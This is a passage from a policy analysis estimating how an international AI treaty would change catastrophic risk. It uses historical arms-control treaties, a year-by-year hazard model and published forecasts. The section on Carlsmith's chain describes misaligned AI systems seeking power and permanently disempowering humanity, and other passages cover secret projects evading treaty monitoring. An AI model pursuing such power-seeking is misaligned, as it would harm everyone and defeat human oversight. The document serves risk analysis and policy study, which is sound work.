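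The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions, but the United States and China could each block a decision against itself.

Treaties with fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken a text as they accommodate more governments. An AI treaty might avoid this if two countries wrote it and eighty others later accepted it unchanged.

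Researchers who measured from signature found the largest effects, those who measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those who measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes in Democracy Without Borders that effective treaties work through socialisation and norms. If so, an AI treaty that countries sign but never bring into force might still reduce the risk somewhat. Governments may also change their policies before a treaty binds them. In that case, a comparison that starts at entry into force includes the improvement in the "before" period, so it isn't attributed to the treaty.

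### Constrain or screen

Countries choose which treaties to join, so members may behave better than non-members for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A treaty constrains a country if it changes what the country does, and it screens countries if those that join would have complied anyway.

To separate the two effects, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for international transactions such as trade. It used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for those that hadn't. If signing explained the whole difference, it would have reduced the rate of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

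Most of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. The Fund encourages countries to sign once they have removed most of their restrictions, so compliance often leads to signing.

The usual remedy is to compare countries with similar economic data. Beth Simmons did this in 2000 and still found a large effect, but no data series measures a government's commitment to open markets. To account for such hidden motives, von Stein estimated one equation to predict which countries sign and two to predict which countries restrict payments, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. Some countries sign when their economic data predict they won't. If they also restrict payments less than predicted, a hidden motive probably explains both. Signatories fit this pattern,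 with a correlation of −0.53 between the unexplained parts of the two decisions.

With this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions. By the second year the effect was almost zero, compared with 23 points under Simmons's method. Depending on the year, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that method attributed to signing.

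Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't show that it fails to constrain. They are right, and von Stein's 13 points are an example of both effects together. They also argued that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed, and that selection bias explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. The range from 31% to 95% is therefore disputed, and a panel should treat it as a sign of how much an estimate can change with the method.

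Screening can still help the countries that join. If the entry requirements are demanding, a country that meets them shows the others that it probably means to comply. An AI treaty could require governments to open their chip clusters to inspection before joining, instead of within 120 days afterwards. But if only cautious countries joined, the treaty would not restrict the most dangerous projects.

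### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a closer precedent because most of its members promise never to build a weapon that others already have. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reviews the statistical evidence. In six of 13 earlier studies, members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

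These studies could not distinguish a country that never wanted the bomb from one that wanted it but gave up because of inspections and the threat of sanctions, because both are treaty members without nuclear weapons. A country that still wants the bomb also has a strong incentive to hide its intentions.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year. They drew on a method that Lupu explains for other treaties in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*. It infers a government's preferences from the treaties it joins, much as political scientists infer a legislator's preferences from votes. Fuhrmann and Lupu then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, while a member had a 1.14% chance,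 which is 83% lower.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but says hidden motives may still distort it. To explain the whole difference, those motives would have to be much more common among non-members than members. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and in any year 20% of countries with a secret interest in the bomb pursued it, compared with 1% of all others. The two estimates would then require about 30% of the matched non-members to have a secret interest, but fewer than 1% of the matched members.

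Von Stein's range gives a rough way to allow for a smaller distortion. The gap between members and non-members is 5.5 percentage points. If hidden motives account for 31% of it, the treaty removes 3.8 points from the 4.9% yearly probability members would have had without it, a cut of 77%. If hidden motives account for 95%, the treaty removes only 0.3 points from 1.4%, a cut of about a fifth. The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, because Fuhrmann and Lupu had already removed some of the selection that von Stein was measuring.

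These are effects on the pursuit of weapons, not on the risk of nuclear war. Likewise, an AI treaty that prevented 77% of forbidden training runs would not necessarily prevent 77% of catastrophes. Some of the danger might come from models that already exist, or from the few developers reckless enough to break the rules.

The NPT may also affect newcomers differently from countries already close to a bomb. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting nuclear programmes but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. If AI treaties work the same way, they would do more to keep new countries out of the race than to stop the United States and China, the two countries the draft agreement is meant to stop.

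### The ozone layer and the world avoided

Scientists could calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated these chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone.

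Part of the ozone loss in Newman and colleagues' simulation was sudden. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

The calculation was possible because chemists had measured in laboratories how chlorine destroys ozone, and those reactions are the same with or without a treaty. Scientists could also test their models against ozone losses that had already happened, especially over Antarctica.

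No similar chemistry or equation converts the computation in an AI training run into a number of deaths, and there has been no AI catastrophe against which to test one. But the simulation also assumed that people would increase production by 3% a year. At that rate, yearly production more than quadruples in fifty years, while at 1% it grows by about two-thirds. An AI forecast needs assumptions about what people will do too.

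The simulated world had no CFC rules, even though the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol. Other countries might have done the same without a treaty. The gap between the real and simulated worlds is therefore probably larger than the protocol's actual effect. A panel would make the same mistake if it compared an AI treaty with unregulated development.

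Even experts on the chemistry could misjudge the treaty's political prospects. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the paper, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a treaty, even if they have no physical model. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares cigarette consumption after countries adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003 with a forecast based on earlier trends. It found no evidence that the treaty had sped up the global decline in smoking. This method needs many years of data on the outcome, and the number of AI catastrophes has been zero every year so far.

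### Cheating that nobody sees

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale from the time it took effect in 1975 until the Soviet Union dissolved. The convention prohibits developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and the Soviet government was one of the three with which other countries deposited their ratifications. Its secret weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

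In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Other governments began to understand the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992.

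*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, lists three things that may keep an arms control agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, to detect it in good time, and to respond to it. The convention had no inspectors and was weak on all three.

Timing may be the hardest part of detecting violations of an AI treaty, because a system that eventually catches most secret weapons programmes could miss most short training runs. If inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together had a 10% chance of exposing a secret project in any year, a 14-year programme like the Soviet one would have a 23% chance of staying hidden, compared with 95% for a six-month training run.

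Seven arms control treaties show how often serious violations have come to light:

| Treaty | In force | Most serious known violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | A Soviet radar in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983 |
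| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | The Soviet programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | A Russian cruise missile, according to the United States; Russia denies it |
| START I | 1994–2009 | None on a large scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | since 1997 | Syria's use of sarin in 2017, four years after it joined |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Perhaps slightly too many Russian warheads in 2024 |

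Five of the seven treaties had a serious violation, if the American account of the INF Treaty is right. In two, the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty, a great power hid its violation for years. These counts are minimums because they can't include violations that are still secret.

Inspections probably explain part of the difference. Both START treaties let each side visit the other's bases, and no violation of either was as large as the Soviet one. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States says Russia developed the forbidden missile several years later. Iraq admitted inspectors, but mainly to the sites it had declared, so a government that relied on their reports would have missed the programme at other sites.

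### How long treaties last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in stages. According to NTI, it took effect in 2011 for ten years, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and was extended for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Vladimir Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, but later said Russia would keep to the treaty's main limits.

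Russia seems mostly to have kept to New START's limits. The US State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that there was no large-scale violation. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently never answered before the deadline, according to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists.

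New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). Six days later, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). The United States meanwhile proposed multilateral talks (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

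New START had a fixed term, so it is an imperfect guide to an AI treaty with no end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty had no end date, and the United States withdrew from them after about 30 and 31 years. Those two treaties, START I and New START were in force for a combined total of about 91 years. If the two withdrawals and Russia's suspension of New START count as collapses, but START I's scheduled expiry doesn't, the collapse rate is about 3.3% per treaty per year.

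Treaties with many members have lasted longer. The NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions have been in force for a combined total of about 138 years, and all three survive. Only North Korea has left the NPT, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But counting only these three famous survivors leaves out treaties that collapsed. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five powers for 13 years, until Japan's withdrawal ended it in 1936. Adding it gives one collapse in 151 treaty-years, or about 0.7% a year.

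An AI treaty would combine features of both groups. With eighty ordinary members, it could resemble the NPT, but it would depend on two rivals, like the agreements between Washington and Moscow. It could survive the departure of almost any member except the United States or China. *Durable institution under fire?* argues that even the NPT, which succeeded while one or two superpowers dominated the world, faces a harder test as China rises and Russia reasserts itself. An annual failure rate closer to 3.3% than to 0.7% therefore seems more realistic. A treaty would have a 19% chance of lasting fifty years at the higher rate, compared with 70% at the lower.

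A treaty's benefits can continue after it ends. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, a decline that NTI partly credits to a series of treaties. A country that leaves an arms treaty needs years to rebuild the weapons it destroyed, but a country that left an AI treaty might be able to resume training within weeks if it still had its chips. The draft agreement's exit rules are meant to prevent this, but a government abandoning the treaty might ignore them.

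### Starting ranges, and whether AI is too different

These cases suggest the following ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the forbidden activity while the treaty lasts | 20% | 80% | NPT estimate, adjusted for hidden motives |
| Chance of collapse in a given year | 0.7% | 3.3% | Treaties with many members; US–Russian treaties |
| Chance of a serious hidden violation over the treaty's life | 30% | 70% | Two or five of the seven arms treaties |

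The ranges are based on a handful of treaties and are not confidence intervals. Given the review by Hoffman and colleagues, a panel member could reasonably think that a treaty without strong enforcement would have no effect. The 70% for hidden violations also overstates how easily violators can avoid detection, because American satellites spotted the Soviet radar while it was still under construction.

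A sceptic can object that AI differs too much from warheads and refrigerants for past treaties to be a useful guide. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and leave physical traces, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in minutes. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability. Governments gave up biological weapons that many generals thought useless, and companies replaced CFCs with affordable substitutes. An AI treaty would require governments and companies to give up something they expect to be worth trillions of dollars.

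An AI treaty may differ most from past treaties in the consequences of cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years without causing a catastrophe. If one secret superintelligence could kill billions of people, a treaty that prevented nine out of ten violations might still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

Some differences favour an AI treaty. AI training might be easier for inspectors to monitor than biological weapons work, which could be hidden in any brewery or vaccine plant, because a frontier data centre uses as much electricity as a city and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

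The objection is strongest against the figure for a treaty's effect, which depends on what the technology does and how easily people can hide it. It is weaker against the collapse rate, since treaties often end because leaders change, relations sour or a rival seems to gain an advantage, all of which can happen whatever the treaty restricts. A panel can show members the ranges after their first answers and ask anyone whose forecast implies a figure outside them to explain what makes AI different. For example, a member who assumes the treaty will certainly last fifty years would have to explain why the United States and China would keep an agreement longer than the United States and Russia ever have.

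## Modelling the two cases year by year

Past treaties suggest ranges for how far an agreement restrains its members and how often agreements collapse, but a panel member still has to turn those ranges into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a treaty cuts the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.05% but has a 4% chance of collapsing each year. If the old risk returns after a collapse, the treaty lowers the fifty-year risk by five percentage points, but most people would struggle to say in their heads whether the answer is five or eleven. Members can instead estimate each part separately and let the panel's staff calculate the overall probability. The government can then see which estimate affects the result most, and a verification specialist can correct the figure for cheating without needing an opinion on how AI systems form goals.

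### A chain of steps

A simple chain has four steps. First, developers build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. Second, the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), or somebody misuses them. Third, safeguards fail. Fourth, the harm passes the 10% threshold. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. A member who answers 80%, 50%, 50% and 70% has an overall forecast of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%.

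The best-known chain of this kind has six steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems would seize power and destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. The systems he had in mind make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He did not consider a treaty, so the last column here is invented:

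| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | With a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 30% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 30% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 40% |
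| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.4% |

A treaty acts most directly on the first step, because limits on training and research delay the systems. The delay gives researchers time to make safe versions easier to build, which lowers the probability of the third step. Inspectors might also stop some unsafe systems before they do great damage, which lowers the probability of the fourth. The incentives stay strong, since a country that cheated successfully would still gain a great deal. Together, the three changes remove almost three-quarters of the risk.

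That is probably too optimistic. Anyone who builds such a system despite the treaty is likely to be a secret project without outside inspectors, or a country that has just left the treaty and is in a hurry. The third step might then stay at 40% and the fourth rise to 80%. The total with a treaty would be 2.9%, and the reduction would shrink from 3.8 percentage points to 2.2. Members should therefore estimate each step separately for the two cases, and picture who would be building the system in each.

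For the model questions, a panel would also have to add misuse, which Carlsmith left out, and end with deaths instead of disempowerment. Members can treat misalignment and misuse as two branches from the second step onwards. The staff then add the probabilities of catastrophe from each branch and subtract the probability that both lead to catastrophe, which would otherwise be counted twice.

### Why long chains give low answers

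Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps tends to push the result down, partly because people treat the steps as more independent than they are. A forecaster might think it equally likely that AI is a dangerous technology or a manageable one. If it is dangerous, each of four steps has an 80% chance of happening. If it is manageable, each has a 20% chance. She would give any single step a 50% chance, and multiplying four of those gives about 6%. But her beliefs imply a probability of about 21%, the average of 0.8^4 and 0.2^4.

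The difference arises because each completed step is evidence that the technology is dangerous, so her answers should rise along the chain, from 50% to 68%, 76% and 79%. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true, and so may not raise their later answers enough.

He also warns that the number of steps can affect the total, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If a panel member never gives any step more than 90%, a ten-step chain can't come to more than 35%, however dangerous she thinks AI is. The outcome can also happen even if a step fails. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his overall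 estimate to more than 10%.

As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. When he used low and high estimates for all six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he filled in the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and would later have said 4%. But because Shah used the same steps, his estimate could share any bias they contain.

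Shorter chains aren't always better. Carlsmith points out that a direct forecast can hide how many things have to go wrong. Combining separate routes to disaster can also bias the answer upwards. Someone who lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 3% chance, because 3% sounds small, gets a 46% chance of at least one disaster.

A panel can use these opposite biases to check its answers. Each member first gives an overall probability. Half the members then estimate a chain of steps to catastrophe, and the other half estimate a chain of ways to avoid it, such as slow technical progress or safeguards that work. If the two halves' results differ widely, or a member's chain gives a different probability from her overall answer, the staff can ask members which steps they doubt.

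### A treaty that can fail

A chain gives the probability of catastrophe by one date, but a treaty may prevent harm for twenty years and then collapse. To include timing, the panel can use annual hazards. The following inputs are illustrative, and none is an estimate of the real risk:

- Without a treaty, the hazard is 0.3% a year.
- While the treaty holds, the hazard is *a*, set at 0.05% a year.
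- The treaty collapses at a rate *c*, set at 4% a year.
- After a collapse, the hazard is *h*.

The 4% is slightly above the 3.3% a year at which American and Russian arms treaties have collapsed, but it may still be too low. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposed US–China agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the group itself sees about a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is equivalent to a constant rate of 6.5% a year, though this rate includes impaired treaties, which might still do some good.

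The calculation is easiest in continuous time. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *T* years is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. When *h* is small, this is almost the same as the earlier formula, (1 − h)^T. With a treaty, the world can avoid a catastrophe for *T* years in two ways.

In one, the treaty holds throughout and no catastrophe happens. Two things could end this state, a catastrophe at rate *a* or a collapse at rate *c*, so it lasts for *T* years with probability

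e^(−(a + c)T).

In the other, the treaty collapses at some time *t*, and the world also gets through the remaining T − t years. The probability of reaching *t* with the treaty intact and no catastrophe is e^(−(a + c)t). The chance of a collapse in the next short interval dt is c dt, and the chance of getting through the rest is e^(−h(T − t)). Adding up all the possible collapse dates gives

∫₀ᵀ c e^(−(a + c)t) e^(−h(T − t)) dt = c × (e^(−hT) − e^(−(a + c)T)) / (a + c − h).

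The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is the sum of the two parts:

S(T) = e^(−(a + c)T) + c × (e^(−hT) − e^(−(a + c)T)) / (a + c − h).

If *h* returns to 0.3%, the first part is 13.2% over fifty years and the second is 77.7%. The remaining 9.1% is the risk of catastrophe. The same formula gives the risk at the three dates in the model questions, which fall 10, 25 and 50 years after the treaty starts:

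| Case | By end of 2037 | By end of 2052 | By end of 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 3.0% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Treaty that never fails | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Treaty may fail, then h = 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Treaty may fail, then h = 0.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 16.2% |

A treaty that never fails removes 11.5 percentage points of risk over fifty years. One with a collapse rate of 4% a year removes only 4.9, even if the world is no more dangerous after the collapse than before the treaty. Such a treaty has an 86% chance of collapsing within the fifty years and is in force for about 22 of them on average. Of the 9.1% risk that remains, 1.1 points come from catastrophes while the treaty holds and 8.0 from catastrophes after it collapses.

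If the hazard after a collapse, *h*, is 0.6% a year, the treaty lowers the total risk up to 2037 or 2052 but raises it up to 2077. The total risks with and without a treaty become equal after about 35 years. They would be equal at fifty years if *h* were about 0.5%. The treaty can therefore raise the later hazard by half, to 0.45% a year, and still slightly reduce the fifty-year risk. The calculation assumes that countries never replace a collapsed treaty. A successor would add more safe years.

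### What decides the hazard after a collapse

When a treaty collapses, countries resume AI development with whatever chips, algorithms and safety research they have by then. The main reason to expect a higher hazard is that chips and algorithms can pile up during the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this case against the AI Futures Project's proposal, which stops rapid software progress from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

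The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly make each other more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an explosion goes about five times as fast with each tenfold increase in computing power. Using that estimate, Forethought calculates that the explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Companies would also have published algorithms too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once. More countries and companies would have the means to join the race.

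The proposal's supporters accept much of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the proposal, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a renewed race could start with 10 or 100 times as much computing power.

A race that is 25 times as fast isn't necessarily 25 times as dangerous. Forethought notes that if extinction were already 99% likely, extra speed could add almost nothing to the risk. But if the risk were 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a stockpile of chips could raise it substantially. The rebound therefore matters most to panel members who think unrestricted AI is moderately dangerous, and the illustrative 13.9% is in that range.

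Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the agreement fails. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If this worked, *h* would fall back towards 0.3%.

Forethought doubts that governments would destroy data centres in response to cheating. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying American data centres, both countries would probably lose theirs. The cheater might already have copied its best models elsewhere, so China would give up its computing power without necessarily catching up. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the economy. Forethought leans towards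 a different agreement that stops the construction of data centres and lets software improve slowly. Adding chips later would be easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. The drawbacks are that software can leak to secret projects and that systems that get their abilities from more computing power may be easier to make safe.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues should give a country that leaves it less to build on than Plan A would, because it also restricts research. At the current threefold annual rate, ten years of progress would reduce the compute needed to train a given capability by a factor of about 59,000. If the ban on research mostly works, a country leaving the treaty can't use those improvements, although chips can still accumulate in monitored data centres.

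Safety research is the main reason to expect a lower hazard. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that learning to control superintelligence would probably take more than a year. He wasn't sure a decade would be enough, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers as capable as human ones, it might take a few years. Plan A would permit such AI systems, but the draft treaty would stop their development. The draft treaty would therefore add less danger to a later race than Plan A, but researchers would also have less help from AI in preparing for one. If the draft treaty collapses, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that the hazard returns to near its old level, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

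The bad relations that end treaties also make a reckless race or a war more likely, which raises *h*. Members should therefore estimate *h* for futures in which the treaty has collapsed, which will on average be worse than a typical future. But a collapse doesn't always start a race. Russia, for example, offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired.

A higher hazard after a collapse might also make a collapse less likely. In Aarne and Petrie's model of when a country would cheat, a country needs a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile when a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an 83% chance when that risk is 20%. If the risk is above one in three, cheating isn't worthwhile even if victory is certain. (Their paper puts this threshold at two-thirds, which seems to be an algebra error.) But a large stock of chips makes a sudden lead more decisive,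 which improves the cheater's chance of winning, so *c* could rise or fall.

A member who can't choose a value for *h* can assign probabilities to two values. If safety research has halved the danger, *h* is 0.15% and the fifty-year risk is 5.2%. If *h* is 0.6%, the risk is 16.2%. The treaty lowers her overall estimate of the risk unless she gives the higher value a probability above 79%.

### What a constant hazard misses

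Many people expect most of the danger to come in the few years when AI overtakes humans. To model that view, suppose superintelligence brings a one-off 14% risk of catastrophe when it arrives. Without a treaty, it arrives within ten years. With a treaty, it arrives five years after the treaty collapses, and there is no risk before then. The treaty again collapses at a rate of 4% a year.

The risk by the end of 2077 is then 11.7% with a treaty, compared with 14% without one. The small improvement comes entirely from futures in which superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2077. If safety research makes the arrival 3% less dangerous with each year of the treaty, the risk falls to about 8%. If the accumulation of chips makes it 3% more dangerous with each year, the risk rises to about 20%. For someone with this view, the treaty's value depends mainly on what people do with the delay.

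A collapse might also cause a short period of extra danger, as countries rush to use their stored chips. Suppose the hazard goes back to 0.3% a year, but the collapse adds a one-off risk. In the original time model, the treaty no longer reduces the fifty-year risk once that one-off risk exceeds about 6%. Members may find this risk easier to judge than a permanently higher hazard, since they only have to imagine the first year or two of the race.

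The hazard may also grow while the treaty holds, because better algorithms gradually reduce the computation needed to train a model. Models as capable as those at the draft treaty's upper training limit could eventually be trained below its lower limit, where nobody monitors them. This would take four years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, 11 years if the research ban slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, and 48 years at 10% a year. Aarne and Petrie expect the same difficulty with any fixed limit on computation, and with older chips that governments cannot control. If the hazard under a treaty started at 0.05% and rose by 5% every year, it would exceed 0.3% after about 37 years, and the fifty-year risk under a treaty that never failed would be 10.2% instead of 2.5%.

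Secret projects could make the hazard rise in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Kokotajlo's case, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is a strong argument for Plan A, in which the open projects keep advancing, but a weaker one for the draft treaty, which stops them from advancing. A secret project with 1% of the world's chips would need 100 days for a training run that would take one day on all the world's chips, and under a long ban it might have years. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

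### Disasters the treaty causes or fails to prevent

Enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe if a strike on a forbidden facility started a war. Plan A places data centres in third countries partly so that a rival can destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Forethought suggests that if a country breaks the deal, AI systems could bomb its data centres without waiting for human approval, in case leaders hesitate. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a war.

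A treaty could also delay AI systems that would have prevented other disasters, such as pandemics. Suppose disasters unrelated to AI have a hazard of 0.1% a year, which advanced AI would cut to 0.08%. Suppose also that enforcing the treaty adds a 0.03% yearly risk of catastrophic war while it holds. If the treaty may fail and both hazards then return to their no-treaty levels, the fifty-year risk from all causes is 13.6% with a treaty and 17.3% without one. The treaty therefore reduces the risk by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 when only AI catastrophes count.

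These side effects would have to be much larger to outweigh the benefit in this example. They could outweigh it with other inputs, so the panel should forecast both deaths from AI and deaths from any cause, and report the reduction in each.

The treaty's cost, K, should also include smaller losses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule, although they think it would create fewer of these openings than the present course does. If a treaty delayed AI that would have prevented 1% of the world's ordinary deaths, the delay would lead to about 600,000 additional deaths a year without ever approaching the threshold for a catastrophe.

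### Which input matters most

The staff can change one input at a time to see how much each affects the answer. The starting case is the treaty that may fail and leaves the hazard at 0.3%. This treaty reduces AI risk over fifty years by 4.9 percentage points. When the no-treaty hazard changes, the other two hazards change in the same proportion.

| Input | Starting value | Low value and reduction | High value and reduction |
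|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard without a treaty | 0.3% | 0.1%: 1.7 points | 0.9%: 11.8 points |
| Hazard while the treaty holds | 0.05% | 0%: 5.9 points | 0.24%: 1.1 points |
| Collapse rate | 4% | 0.7%: 9.6 points | 6.5%: 3.3 points |
| Hazard after a collapse | 0.3% | 0.1%: 10.1 points | 0.9%: −8.7 points |

The hazard after the treaty collapses has the largest effect on how much the treaty reduces risk. Moving this hazard from its low to its high value changes the reduction by almost 19 percentage points, and no other input here can make the treaty harmful. The hazard without a treaty has the second-largest effect, about 10 points. Making the treaty perfectly effective while it lasts adds only one point to the reduction, because most of the remaining risk comes after the treaty ends.

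The ranking depends on the range chosen for each input. The ranges for the collapse rate and the hazard while the treaty holds are based partly on past treaties, but the threefold changes to the other two hazards are arbitrary. Someone confident that the effects of safety research and accumulated chips would roughly cancel out could use a narrower range for *h*, and the no-treaty hazard would then matter most.

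Changing one input at a time also hides how the inputs interact. If the hazard after a collapse is 0.9%, the treaty is harmful at a collapse rate of 4%, but at a rate of 0.7% it still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5.8 percentage points, because in most futures it never collapses. A government that fears a rebound can therefore try to make the treaty last longer as well as limit the hazard after a collapse.

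The staff should compare each member's calculated result with her direct answers to the model questions. Suppose she puts the fifty-year risk at 14% without a treaty and 3% with one, but her separate estimates match the starting case and give 9.1% with a treaty. She has probably pictured a treaty that never fails, or she may expect countries to replace it soon after a collapse, which the formula leaves out. An interviewer can ask her which she meant, and she can then change either her answer or the model.

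## What panels have estimated so far

The yearly hazards in the model above are illustrative, so a panel's staff would want published forecasts to compare them with. Most of those forecasts, including the AI Impacts surveys and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, describe a single future. A few compare a less restricted future with one in which AI progresses more slowly, people take more precautions, or governments cooperate more closely.

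### Slow and rapid progress

The comparison that comes closest to the model questions in its definition of harm is from the ninth wave of LEAP, the standing panel of AI experts, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its members estimated the chance of a catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold, in two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

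| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples such as Pulitzer-worthy novels and new cures for cancer that AI develops independently.

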